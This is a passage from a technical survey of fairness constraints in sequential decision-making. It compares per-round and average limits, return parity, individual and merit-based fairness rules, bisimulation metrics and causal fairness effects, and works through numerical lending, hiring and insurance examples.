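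| The average over the run | $\big\lvert\frac1H\sum_t g_t\big\rvert\le\varepsilon$ | Yes, a single signed cost |
| Discounted returns | $\big\lvert\sum_t\gamma^t g_t\big\rvert\le\varepsilon$ | Yes, a single signed cost |
| Total benefit relative to total need | $\Big\lvert\frac{S_1}{D_1}-\frac{S_2}{D_2}\Big\rvert\le\varepsilon$ | No, because the policy can change the denominators |

To limit every round separately, the designer includes the round number in the state. The cost for round 3 is then the usual signed cost in round 3 and zero in all other rounds. With eight rounds and two groups, this requires 16 inequalities, whereas limiting the average requires two.

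A signed average is a weak constraint because opposite gaps cancel. Suppose the gap alternates between +0.3 and −0.3 for ten rounds. The average is exactly 0, so the policy satisfies any limit on the average, but it violates a per-round limit of 0.1 in every round. Discounting hardly helps. If the alternation goes on forever and γ is 0.9, the discounted average is only about 0.016.

Averaging the absolute values of the gaps gives 0.3, which shows the problem. This average is no longer an additive cost, because taking the absolute value requires knowing the whole round's gap first. The designer can still fit it into a linear programme by adding an unknown u_t for each round, requiring it to be at least g_t and at least −g_t, and limiting the average of the u_t.

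Whether unfairness in one year can acceptably cancel out unfairness in another depends on who gets the compensation. In Wen and colleagues' model, the same people keep coming back, so a group that does badly this year can do well next year. But a university admits different applicants each year, so favouring women one year does not compensate the women it rejected the year before.

One argument for averages is that they leave room to make up for past unfairness. A bank that favours the minority by 0.4 in two rounds out of ten and treats the groups equally in the other eight has an average gap of 0.08. That satisfies a limit of 0.1 on the average, but a limit of 0.1 on each round would forbid the two rounds that favour the minority.

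Balakrishnan and colleagues compare the two kinds of limit in a ten-step version of their health-care example. At each step, a government decides whether to subsidise the care of two people, whose health changes as a result. The disparity at each step is the first person's benefit minus the second's, and the limit is 4. For comparison, benefits range from 0 to 8 in the one-step version.

The unconstrained policy exceeds the limit. A policy with a per-step limit stays below 4 at every step, while a policy with an average limit keeps the average below 4 but exceeds 4 at some steps. These results are expected from the definitions, so the study is more useful as an illustration than as a test.

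The paper's formula for the per-step limit has a flaw as printed. It takes the maximum of the signed disparity over the ten steps and then limits the absolute value of that maximum. If the disparity is +1 at nine steps and −9 at the tenth, the maximum is +1, so the formula does not limit the larger gap at the tenth step. Taking the absolute value at each step before taking the maximum fixes this.

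A limit on the largest disparity in a run is also stricter than a limit on each step's expected disparity. Suppose two people are equally ill, and a coin toss at each step decides which of them gets the subsidy. The expected disparity is zero at every step, even though each toss leaves one of them without it. To limit the largest disparity in a run, the designer can record the largest disparity so far in the state and impose it as a cost at the final step.

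### A limit in every round

Deng and colleagues developed a learning method that applies either demographic parity or equal opportunity in every round. The policy may use different rules for the two groups.

The bank doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it learns them over many episodes. In each episode, it follows at least one person from each group through all H rounds. It counts how often each state-action pair leads to each next state, and adds a bonus to the estimated reward of pairs it has rarely seen, so that it tries them more often. It also starts with a looser fairness limit and tightens it as data accumulate. Without this slack, estimation errors could make the best fair policy look unfair, and the method would rule it out.

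Their theorem covers the policy π_k that the method uses in episode k. With high probability, once k is large enough,

$$\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lvert g_h(\pi_k)\rvert=O\Big(k^{-1/3}\sqrt{HS\,\ln(S^2HAk^3/\delta)}\Big),$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and g_h is the gap in whichever rate the designer has chosen. A similar bound with an additional factor of H covers the reward that the policy loses relative to the best fair one. The sum uses absolute values, so gaps can't cancel. It does average over rounds, however, and an average of 0.01 over eight rounds would be compatible with a gap of 0.08 in one of them.

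Halving the bound takes about eight times as many episodes. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, S is 10, A is 2, H is 8, and the last policy update comes after 262,144 episodes. If the constant hidden in the O were 1 and δ were 0.05, the bound would be about 0.97, which barely restricts a gap that can't exceed 1. At this scale, the theorem mainly shows that the bound falls toward zero as the number of episodes grows.

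The theorem also relies on two strong assumptions. Every state must be reachable in one step from every other state, whatever the bank does, which rules out permanent exclusion from credit. The best fair policy must take each action with at least some minimum probability at every score. A policy that always refuses applicants with the lowest score, as most banks would, doesn't meet this condition.

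The experiment uses credit-score data for white and Black borrowers, with score changes that Deng and colleagues specified. At the same score, the bank earns nine times as much from a repaid loan in one group as in the other, and loses a ninth as much from a default. If only one round counted, lending to a member of the disfavoured group would be profitable only if the chance of repayment exceeded 90%, compared with 10% for the other group. The experiment therefore tests whether the constraint can restrain a bank whose objective heavily favours one group.

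Deng and colleagues compare their method with an unconstrained policy and with policies trained with 1, 10 or 1,000 times the squared gap subtracted from the reward. Their method settles at a stable level of violation, and its results vary less between repeated runs. In the preprint, they also claim that it achieves smaller violations than the alternatives at the same reward. They leave that claim out of the published version, so it is safer to conclude only that the method is more predictable.

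They suggest extending the method to endless runs by limiting γ^h times the gap in round h. The limit would have to shrink at the same rate as γ^h. Otherwise, with γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.1, the discounted gap would be below the limit from round 22 onwards even if one group got everything.

### Equal returns

A designer can require that the groups do equally well over the whole run rather than in each round. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022) call this return parity in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*. They model the two groups as two MDPs with the same states and actions but possibly different starting points, transitions and rewards. They require |η₁ − η₂| ≤ ε, where η_z is group z's expected discounted return. In their main application, a recommender system, the reward is the user's satisfaction, so the decision-maker's reward is also the individual's benefit.

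This threshold applies to a discounted total, so it can look looser than it is. With γ = 0.99, a return gap of 1 is an average gap of only 0.01 per round.

Like demographic parity, return parity may be impossible. Chi and colleagues show that even the smallest achievable gap can be arbitrarily large.

When policies can affect the gap, Chi and colleagues split it into three sources. Let μ_z(s) be the share of (discounted) time that group z spends in state s, and let π_z and r_z be its policy and reward function. Changing one ingredient at a time gives

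$$\begin{aligned}(1-\gamma)(\eta_1-\eta_2)=\;&\sum_{s,a}\mu_1(s)\,\pi_1(a|s)\,[r_1(s,a)-r_2(s,a)]\\&+\sum_{s,a}\mu_1(s)\,[\pi_1(a|s)-\pi_2(a|s)]\,r_2(s,a)\\&+\sum_{s,a}[\mu_1(s)-\mu_2(s)]\,\pi_2(a|s)\,r_2(s,a).\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the part of the gap that arises because the groups get different rewards from the same treatment. The middle line comes from treating people in the same state differently, and the bottom line from the groups spending their time in different states. Bounding each line separately gives their theorem:

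$$\lvert\eta_1-\eta_2\rvert\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max_{s,a}\lvert r_1-r_2\rvert+R\,\mathbb{E}_s\lVert\pi_1(\cdot|s)-\pi_2(\cdot|s)\rVert_1+d(\mu_1,\mu_2)\Big).$$

Here R is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The expectation can use either group's distribution over states, whichever gives the smaller result. The distance d is the largest difference between the two groups' averages for any function in a chosen class, which must include the groups' reward functions.

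If both groups have the same rewards and the bank or recommender uses the same policy for both, only the last term remains. A policy can then close the gap by leading the two groups into similar states. (When Chi and colleagues state this special case, they leave out the factor 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.)

Similar states are sufficient but not necessary for equal returns. If one group mostly watches comedies, the other mostly watches thrillers, and both are equally satisfied, the return gap is zero while the distance between their states may be large. Making their states more similar would then reduce satisfaction without making anything fairer.

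Chi and colleagues build their training method on this last term. A neural network for each group converts users' histories into features, and training pulls the two groups' features closer together. Each update that does this changes only the network of the group with the higher return, to avoid harming the other group. However, the theorem is about the states that people visit, and training could make the features more alike without making people's experiences more alike.

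They tested the method on simulated users built from two sets of real ratings: a million film ratings from more than 6,000 people, and a set of book ratings. Each user received 32 recommendations in a row. They grouped film users by age or gender and book users by age. More frequent alignment reduced the gap in returns between groups in all three settings, but also reduced overall returns.

Chi and colleagues also tried Achiam and colleagues' algorithm for constrained MDPs, but its training didn't converge. They suspect the reason is that the algorithm requires a cost fixed by the state and action, whereas the reward gap keeps changing during training. But the return gap can be expressed with a fixed signed cost if the state includes group membership, so noisy estimates of the gap may be a better explanation.

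### Benefit relative to need

Equal totals may be the wrong goal when one group needs more. If twice as many people in one district fall ill, equal numbers of treatments leave more of its patients untreated. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proposes a criterion called Equal Long-term Benefit Rate (ELBERT), which compares the ratio of total benefit to total need:

$$\rho_z(\pi)=\frac{S_z}{D_z}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\text{benefit}_{z,t}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\text{need}_{z,t}\big]}.$$

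If need is the number of qualified applicants and benefit is the number of them approved, then with γ = 1 this is the approval rate among qualified applicants over the whole run. D'Amour and colleagues call it the aggregate true positive rate.

This rate can differ between groups even when the approval rates match in every round. Suppose the bank approves 90% of qualified applicants from both groups in round one and 50% from both in round two. The majority has 80 qualified applicants in each round, and 112 of its 160 applications succeed, or 70%. The minority has 20 in round one and 80 in round two, and 58 of its 100 succeed, or 58%. The minority's rate is lower because most of its qualified applicants applied in the stricter round. This can't happen with demographic parity and fixed group sizes, because the overall gap is then the average of the gaps in each round, which is small when those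 gaps are small.

As with equal opportunity based on current qualification, no fixed cost function reproduces the gap. ELBERT gets round this during training by using the slope of the ratio. By the quotient rule,

$$\nabla\rho_z=\frac{1}{D_z}\big(\nabla S_z-\rho_z\nabla D_z\big).$$

This is the slope of an ordinary return whose reward is (benefit − ρ_z × need) / D_z, with ρ_z and D_z held at their current values. If the group's current rate is 0.6, approving a qualified applicant contributes 0.4 and refusing one contributes −0.6, before dividing by D_z. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can use this reward if they keep updating ρ_z and D_z.

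The method subtracts a penalty from the reward for any difference in rates, so it encourages a small gap but doesn't guarantee one. In one simulated task, a larger penalty reduced the gap, with diminishing effect, and slowed training. It also led to slightly higher rewards, which *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* presents as a sign that fairness may help a policy get more reward. But a penalty can't raise the highest achievable reward. If the result isn't noise, training with a smaller penalty must have stopped short of the best policy, and the larger penalty happened to lead it to a better one.

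More seriously, the ratio ignores changes in need. Suppose 100 people apply for a loan in each of two rounds, and a bank approves 50 each time, or 50%. A second bank also receives 100 applications in round one but approves only 40, and the 60 people it refuses are too discouraged to apply again. In round two, it approves all 40 who return. The second bank has approved 80 of 140 applications, or 57%, so it scores better despite making fewer loans. The paper acknowledges this problem and shows that the method also works with extra terms in the objective that regulate demand.

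## Can individual fairness be written as a cost?

Two groups can have equal approval rates even if people with nearly identical records get opposite answers. Individual fairness is meant to prevent this, and *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes two different requirements under the term. A similarity rule requires that similar people get similar chances, while a merit rule forbids a decision-maker from preferring a worse option to a better one. A merit rule is linear in the occupancy measure because it compares options within a single state. A similarity rule usually compares decisions made in different states, in which case it isn't linear.

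### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed the similarity rule for classifiers. It assumes a distance d, which measures how different two people are for the task at hand. The probabilities of the outcomes they face may differ by no more than that distance. For a bank that offers or refuses loans, this means

$$|\pi(\text{offer}\mid s)-\pi(\text{offer}\mid s')|\le d(s,s')\quad\text{for every pair of states } s,s'.$$

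Some policy always satisfies the rule, because the bank can give everyone the same chance.

Suppose loans are profitable above a score of 50, and the distance between applicants limits the change in their chance of approval to 5 percentage points per point of score. An unconstrained bank refuses an applicant at 49 and approves one at 51. Under the similarity rule, the chance of approval must rise from 0 to 100% over at least 20 points. If applicants are evenly spread and the bank's expected profit rises steadily with the score, the most profitable policy raises the chance steadily from 0 at a score of 40 to 100% at 60. An applicant at 45 then has a 25% chance of getting a loan, although the bank expects to lose money on it.

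*Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rule creates such a zone of randomised decisions around the cut-off. Contextual bandits are simpler than MDPs because a decision doesn't affect who arrives next. With several features, the cut-off becomes a surface, and the bank has to learn the best chance of approval at each point along it. For T applicants with d features, where d is at least 4, this adds a loss of order T^((d−2)/(d−1)) to the usual √T. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, √T is 1,000 for a million applicants, while the extra term is 10,000 with four features and about 215,000 with ten.

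### Why the rule is not one expected cost

Write ν(s) for the total occupancy of state s. The chance of an offer there is ν(s,offer)/ν(s), so the rule becomes

$$\frac{\nu(s,\text{offer})}{\nu(s)}-\frac{\nu(s',\text{offer})}{\nu(s')}\le d(s,s'),$$

together with the same inequality in the other direction. In Xue and colleagues' setting, the denominators are fixed and each inequality is linear. In an MDP, the policy can change both denominators, which is the same problem that arose for equal opportunity based on current qualification.

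For example, if policy A approves everyone and policy B refuses everyone, both satisfy the rule for any distance. Approvals raise scores, so under A 75% of people reach a score of 60 and the rest have 59, while under B 25% reach 60 and 75% have 59. If a fair coin assigns each person to A or B, the bank approves 75% of people who score 60 and only 25% of those who score 59. A one-point difference in score then comes with a 50-percentage-point difference in the chance of approval. Averaging the two policies' approval probabilities in each round would satisfy the rule, but it wouldn't average their returns.

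The rule also needs a constraint for each pair of states. With n states there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, or 190 for 20 credit scores and 499,500 for 1,000 states. Far fewer constraints are enough if the states lie on a line and distances add up along it. The 20 scores then need only 19 constraints, one for each neighbouring pair, because these imply the rest.

A designer could instead average the violations over all pairs and cap the average. If 100 applicants have identical records, the rule allows no difference in their chances of approval. Suppose the bank approves 98 with certainty and refuses the other 2. Of the 4,950 pairs, 196 contain one approved and one refused applicant, so the average violation is about 0.04. The policy passes a cap of 0.05 even though two people have no chance of a loan. With 1,000 identical applicants, the same cap would let the bank refuse 25. Capping the largest violation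 would prevent this, but that amounts to imposing all the pairwise constraints again.

Checking a sample of people has a similar weakness. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that a sample can't guarantee that the rule holds for every pair in the population.

One way to avoid the long list of constraints is to restrict the kind of policy the algorithm can learn. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that matches buyers and sellers on a financial exchange. It puts demographic parity and equalised odds into the costs of a constrained MDP, but enforces individual fairness through the neural network itself. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs only by a limited factor, and the product of these factors limits the whole network. This limit applies to every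 pair of states, including states the policy never visits. The drawback is that "similar" now means close in the network's raw inputs. If those inputs include a person's group, the method treats two people who differ only by group as different.

### Fairness signals from a history of decisions

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) uses averages, computing group and individual fairness measures over a sliding window of recent decisions, because comparing each new person with everyone before them soon takes too much computation. Such a measure is an ordinary cost only if the state includes the window. Each measure is zero at perfect fairness and negative otherwise. The algorithm treats it as an extra objective, not a constraint, and learns many policies with different trade-offs for stakeholders to choose from.

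Their main individual measure, as printed, is

$$F=-1+\frac1n\sum_{i\ne j}\big[d(i,j)-D(M_i,M_j)\big],$$

where n is the number of pairs and D measures how much the action probabilities for i and j differ. Because the measure is an average, a very different pair whom the policy treats alike can offset an identical pair whom it treats differently. There is also a more basic problem. The sum splits into the average distance minus the average difference in treatment, and for a given set of people the policy controls only the second part. The measure therefore rewards treating everyone alike, however different they are, and choosing another distance only shifts the score.

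A second measure, called consistency, compares the decision about each person with the decisions about their five nearest neighbours. The distance determines who those neighbours are.

Cimpean and colleagues tested the framework in two simulations, with ten runs of 500,000 steps each. In the first, a company builds a team of 100 from applicants modelled on the Belgian population, and the group measures compare men with women. In the second, a credit-card company decides which transactions to check, and the measures compare two continents with different fraud rates.

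In the hiring simulation, policies trained only for reward scored between −119 and −135 on the main individual measure. Policies trained only for that measure scored between −31 and −37, but their rewards were 32 to 42 points below the best, 46.5. Policies trained for consistency did badly on the main measure, and vice versa. Cimpean and colleagues note that one measure uses the probabilities of actions while the other uses the actions themselves. In fraud detection, the group measures conflicted with one another more often than in hiring, and the choice of distance affected the individual scores more.

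The paper concludes that fairness reduces reward only slightly, but its results for hiring seem to contradict this. When policies were trained for reward, one group measure and one individual measure together over a window of 1,000 decisions, the representative policies fell 17 to 49 points short of the maximum reward, and even the best lost more than a third of it.

When 70% of applicants were men and the reward for men included a bonus of 0.1, the learned policies scored better on fairness. Cimpean and colleagues take this as evidence that the framework can learn fair policies from a biased reward. However, hiring everyone would also explain the results for five of the ten representative policies. These five have perfect consistency and no gap in hiring rates, whether among all applicants, qualified ones or unqualified ones. Their gap in accuracy also equals their gap in the share of hires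 who were qualified, as it would if everyone were hired.

### Who chooses the distance?

If the distance between two people is always zero, the bank has to give everyone the same chance, and if it is always one, the rule has no effect. Whoever chooses the distance therefore settles most of the moral question before any algorithm runs.

Dwork and colleagues take the distance as given. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) reads them as wanting society to set and revise it from outside, in the spirit of Rawls, and mentions a human arbiter as an alternative. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe one principled way to set the distance, luck egalitarianism, which leaves out attributes people can't control. Suppose two loan applicants earn the same, but one has no savings because of a long illness. A bank that wants to predict repayment would treat them as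 different, while a luck egalitarian would treat them as alike. Cimpean and colleagues leave sensitive attributes out of their distances but say stakeholders have to make the final choice.

The algorithm can also use complaints to learn the distance. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018), an oracle receives the probabilities the algorithm used in each round and identifies every pair of people whose treatment broke the rule. The rule applies only to people considered in the same round. If it applied across rounds, no algorithm could guarantee both approaching the best fair policy and rarely breaking the rule. Xue and colleagues assume that the distance is known and require each round's policy to satisfy the rule for everyone who might apply, not only those present. Similar people who apply in different rounds can still get different chances, because the policy changes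 as the algorithm learns.

### A distance computed from behaviour

Another option is to compute the distance from the MDP itself. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. A bisimulation metric measures how far two states are from this. For a fixed policy π it satisfies

$$d(s,s')=|r_\pi(s)-r_\pi(s')|+\gamma\,W_d(s,s').$$

Here r_π is the expected reward, and W_d is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one state's distribution over next states into the other's. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, one computes it by starting with a guess and applying the formula repeatedly. If one person yields a reward of 0.6 in every round and another yields 0.5, with γ = 0.9, then d = 0.1 + 0.9d, which gives d = 1, the same as the gap between their discounted returns. In general, d is at least as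 large as this gap.

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) uses this bound to enforce group parity without a constraint. The method learns a reward correction for each group that brings the groups closer together. In one version, it also changes the credit scores the bank sees, for example by adding more points when a disadvantaged applicant repays. An ordinary algorithm then maximises the corrected reward.

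This method uses a distance between individuals, but it isn't individual fairness. It compares people of equal rank within their groups, such as the two median applicants, because the groups' scores may hardly overlap. Two applicants with the same history can look different to the bank if they belong to different groups. A small distance after the correction guarantees similar corrected returns, but not necessarily similar returns under the original reward. The original reward here is the bank's profit, so even equal returns under it wouldn't mean equal benefits for applicants, and the case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

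In simulated lending over 10,000 decisions, a standard algorithm approved 95% of the advantaged applicants who would have repaid, but only 42% of the disadvantaged ones. With the new method, both figures were 100%, the gap in credit scores fell from 3.02 to 2.24, and the bank's return fell by about 7%. The policy may have approved almost everyone, because repayment at any given score is partly luck, which makes it hard to approve every future repayer otherwise. In simulated college admissions, the share of capable disadvantaged applicants admitted rose from 22% to 100%, while the college's return barely changed. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues say that proving that such methods converge is still an open problem.

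### Equal groups and unequal twins

A policy that equalises groups can treat identical people differently. Suppose a bank has 100 majority applicants, 60 with high scores, and 100 minority applicants, 40 with high scores. A loan to a high scorer earns 1, and a loan to a low scorer loses 0.5. Without constraints, the bank approves all the high scorers and earns 100.

Demographic parity requires the bank to close the gap of 20 approvals. Refusing 20 high-scoring majority applicants would cost 20, while approving 20 low-scoring minority applicants costs 10. The bank therefore approves low-scoring minority applicants with probability one third and never approves low-scoring majority applicants. Two people with the same low score now have different chances of approval because of their group. Among the 60 low-scoring minority applicants, 20 get a loan and 40 with identical records don't.

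If the distance depends on the score alone, the similarity rule gives applicants with the same score the same chance of approval in both groups, p_high for high scorers and p_low for low scorers. The groups' approval rates still differ by 0.2 × (p_high − p_low), so exact parity requires p_high = p_low. The bank then does best by approving everyone, which lowers its profit to 50, compared with 90 under parity alone. If the regulator tolerates a gap of 0.1, the bank can approve all the high scorers and half the low scorers and earn 75.

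The remaining lottery is harder to object to under the similarity rule. Xue and colleagues say their version of the rule applies before the draw, so similar people can still get different decisions. Group constraints sometimes require randomising, and the similarity rule often does too. A policy that never randomises can't move gradually from refusing to approving, so if a chain of small steps connects all the applicants, the policy has to treat them all the same to satisfy the rule.

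Using the same random draw for many applicants reduces the problem. In the earlier example, where the chance of approval rises from 0% at a score of 40 to 100% at 60, the bank could draw one cut-off between 40 and 60 each morning and apply it to everyone that day. Each applicant's chance of approval stays the same, but identical applicants on the same day always get the same answer. With separate draws, two applicants who both score 50 would get different answers half the time. Identical applicants who apply on different days can still get different answers.

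### Never preferring a worse option

The merit rule that Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues introduced compares actions in the same state, such as which of several applicants to hire. Let Q*(s,a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A learning algorithm is fair if, with high probability, the following holds in every round:

$$Q^*(s,a)\ge Q^*(s,a')\ \Rightarrow\ \Pr(a\mid s,h)\ge\Pr(a'\mid s,h),$$

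where h is everything the algorithm has observed so far. The rule uses long-term reward because a rule based on immediate reward would forbid a company from hiring people who need training first.

If Q* is known, this is easy to write as a cost. Both actions belong to the same state, so the denominators cancel and the requirement becomes ν(s,a′) − ν(s,a) ≤ 0. But the constraint is then unnecessary, because an optimal policy chooses only the best actions and so satisfies the rule as long as it splits ties evenly. A policy that chooses uniformly at random also satisfies it.

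Learning is the difficult part, because the algorithm must not favour an action until it has good evidence that the action is at least as good as the others. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a chain of n states. In each state, "right" moves one step along the chain and "left" returns to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which may give 1. Until the algorithm reaches the last state, it has no evidence that "right" is better, so it has to choose between the two actions with equal probability. With 30 states, an unrestricted algorithm can reach the end in 29 moves. A fair one has to pick "right" 29 times in a row by chance, which takes about a billion rounds on average. With k actions, the time grows as kⁿ.

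Even if a worse action may be up to α more likely than a better one, the lower bound is still too high, at order (k/(1+kα))ⁿ. For k = 2 actions, n = 30 states and α = 0.1, that is about 4.5 million rounds, ignoring constants.

A different relaxation, which works better, allows the algorithm to favour an action whose long-term reward is worse by at most α. Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm for it, Fair-E³. In unfamiliar states, Fair-E³ acts at random until it can estimate the value of each action. In familiar states, it chooses only among actions that seem close to the best, either to reach unfamiliar states or to earn reward. It needs time polynomial in the number of states.

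However, the bound contains the factor k^(1/(1−γ)), and Jabbari and colleagues prove that an exponential dependence on 1/(1−γ) is unavoidable. With two actions (k = 2), the factor is about 1,000 for γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore of little use when outcomes a hundred rounds away matter.

The rule also permits what Jabbari and colleagues call conditional discrimination, in which an employer always chooses group A's applicant when that applicant is better but tosses a coin when group B's applicant is better. They present the rule as a minimum requirement, which makes their impossibility results stronger. Cimpean and colleagues object that the rule defines merit as value to the decision-maker. Under that definition, a card company could flag more transactions from one continent merely because fraud is more common there.

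Merit and similarity rules can conflict. If two similar applicants are worth 0.51 and 0.50 to an employer, the merit rule allows the employer to hire the first every time, while a strict similarity rule requires giving them nearly equal chances of being hired. The similarity rule would also let the employer slightly favour the second, which the merit rule forbids.

### Benefit in proportion to contribution

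Equity theory holds that people should benefit in proportion to what they contribute. Balakrishnan and colleagues write this as a limit on

$$\left|\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_i]}{b_i}-\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_j]}{b_j}\right|\quad\text{for every pair } i,j,$$

where R_i is person i's benefit and b_i is their contribution. If one person contributes 3 and another contributes 1, benefits of 6 and 2 satisfy the principle exactly. Equal benefits of 4 each leave a gap of about 2.7.

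This pairwise rule about individuals fits a constrained MDP if the contributions are fixed, because it compares the expected benefits of specific people, and each expectation is linear in the occupancy measure. For two people i and j with benefits R and contributions b, the cost is R_i/b_i − R_j/b_j, with one inequality for each direction. The common-level method for many groups also works here, so the designer needn't list all the pairs.

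A policy could affect how much people contribute, for example if training one employee and not another changes how much each produces. The rule then stops being linear if the designer divides total expected benefit by total expected contribution. Dividing benefit by contribution at each step keeps the cost linear but measures something slightly different. Balakrishnan and colleagues list equity theory among the principles their framework can express, but don't test it in their case studies. Equity theory also gives nothing to people who can't contribute, so it would be a poor fit for their own example of subsidised health care.

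## How do causal fairness criteria become constraints?

Two groups may have different approval rates because the decision-maker treats people in the same position differently, or because the groups differ in health, income or something else that affects the decision. Demographic parity counts the whole gap, whereas a causal criterion can limit just the part that arises through causal paths someone has judged unfair. When the policy makes a single decision about each person, this limit can be an ordinary cost. Over repeated decisions, a limit on the total effect of group membership usually remains an ordinary cost, but a limit on the direct effect doesn't, because the policy changes the quantities that define the cost.

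### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

*Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), introduces the basic concepts with an example about scurvy. Eating fruit raises a sailor's intake of vitamin C, which prevents scurvy. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graph for this example has one arrow from fruit to vitamin C and another from vitamin C to scurvy. It has no arrow from fruit to scurvy, because fruit prevents scurvy only through vitamin C.

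Each variable also has a structural equation, which computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise stands for everything the model leaves out, such as a sailor's constitution.

An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value. The notation do(fruit = yes) means making every sailor eat fruit, whatever they would have chosen. This differs from looking at the sailors who chose fruit, because they may be healthier for other reasons. If wealth affects both diet and health but is missing from the data, it is a hidden confounder.

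A counterfactual question is about one case, such as whether a sailor who got scurvy would have stayed healthy with more fruit. To answer it, one infers the sailor's noise terms from what happened, changes the equation for fruit, and recomputes the result with the same noise.

### One gap with two causes

Suppose an insurer decides whether to approve applications for health cover. G is a protected attribute with values 0 and 1, and it affects both the applicant's health H and the decision D. Health also affects the decision. The probability of good health is 0.8 if G = 1 and 0.5 if G = 0. The insurer approves applications with these probabilities:

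| | Good health (H = 1) | Poor health (H = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| G = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| G = 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The total effect of G is the difference in approval rate between do(G = 1) and do(G = 0) when health can change in response to G. The approval rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 under do(G = 1) and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50 under do(G = 0), so the total effect is 0.32.

The direct effect comes from changing G in the insurer's decision while leaving health as it would be with G = 0. The approval rate is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, which makes the direct effect 0.20. Changing only health gives an approval rate of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so the effect through health is 0.12.

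If the limit is 0.25, the insurer violates a constraint on the total effect but meets one on the direct effect. Which effect to constrain depends on whether the insurer may fairly take health into account when G itself affects health, and that can't be determined from the data.

The two parts add up to the total only because good health raises the chance of approval by 0.4 in both groups. If the insurer approved every healthy applicant with G = 1, the total effect would be 0.40 and the effect through health would still be 0.12. The direct effect would be 0.25 with health held at its level for G = 0 and 0.28 with health held at its level for G = 1, so a constraint has to specify the reference group.

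Limits on the two effects can also conflict. To bring the total effect to zero, the insurer would have to treat the healthier group worse at each level of health, offsetting the advantage that group gets from its health. It can bring both effects to zero in this way only if health stops affecting approval rates on average. The direct effect can also be zero when treatment is unequal. If the insurer favoured G = 1 by 0.2 among healthy applicants and G = 0 by 0.2 among the rest, the direct effect would be zero, because half of the reference group is healthy.

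### Why the cost depends on the policy

If half of all applicants have G = 1, the total effect equals the expected signed cost for demographic parity, where the cost is +2 for approving someone with G = 1 and −2 for approving someone with G = 0.

The direct effect needs different weights, so that the group with G = 1 counts as if it had the other group's health. Let p₁ and p₀ be the groups' shares of applicants. The cost of an approval is

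$$C(g,h)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{p_1}\cdot\dfrac{P(h\mid G=0)}{P(h\mid G=1)} & \text{if } g=1,\\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{p_0} & \text{if } g=0.\end{cases}$$

Approving an applicant with G = 1 has a cost of 2 × 0.5/0.8 = 1.25 if the applicant is healthy and 2 × 0.5/0.2 = 5 if the applicant is in poor health. Of all applicants, 36% are healthy, have G = 1 and are approved, 5% are in poor health, have G = 1 and are approved, and 25% have G = 0 and are approved. The expected cost is therefore 0.36 × 1.25 + 0.05 × 5 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.20, which is the correct value.

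These costs are fixed numbers as long as the insurer can't influence health. But suppose 90% of people with cover are in good health a year later, compared with 40% of those without. Under the policy in the table, 82% of people with G = 1 and 50% of people with G = 0 have cover, so 81% of the first group and 65% of the second are healthy in the second year. Approving someone with G = 1 in poor health then costs 2 × 0.35/0.19, or about 3.7. If the insurer had approved everyone in the first year, the groups would be equally healthy, and the same approval would cost 2. The cost of a decision therefore depends on the policy followed before it, which the definition of a constrained MDP doesn't allow.

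The total effect's cost doesn't depend on the policy because it uses only the groups' shares of the population, which don't change. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that other costs in their framework can depend on the policy. They used a standard solver that assumes fixed costs, and report that it still worked well in a simulation of health-care subsidies and on recorded bail decisions. These results are encouraging, but the solver's theory doesn't cover costs that change with the policy.

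Wen and colleagues keep the cost function fixed by adjusting only people's starting states. In their example, a bank may use income even if past discrimination has lowered it, and the bank isn't responsible for making up the difference. Their constraint gives majority applicants the starting incomes they would have had as minority members, then requires both groups to receive the same average benefit over the whole run. For the insurer, this means assigning the weights 1.25 and 5 according to each person's starting health. The weights never change, and the constraint stays linear if the state always includes starting health.

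However, this approach excuses only the initial difference. If majority members' incomes later grow faster and they get more loans as a result, the gap counts as unfair, even though the bank is allowed to use income. The comparison also treats the groups differently, so Wen and colleagues suggest adding a second constraint with the groups swapped.

### The SCALES scheme

The SCALES framework divides a fairness principle into up to three components. The utility component is the choice of welfare function in the reward. The non-causal component is a constraint that one can calculate from records of what the policy did. The causal component requires a causal model, and limits

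$$\mathrm{PCE}_\sigma=\mathbb{E}\big[y_{x_1\text{ along }\sigma,\;x_0\text{ elsewhere}}\mid o\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[y_{x_0}\mid o\big].$$

This path-specific counterfactual effect is the expected change in a result y when the attribute changes from x₀ to x₁, but only along the chosen paths σ. The condition o is what we already know about the person. If o is empty, the effect is an average over the population.

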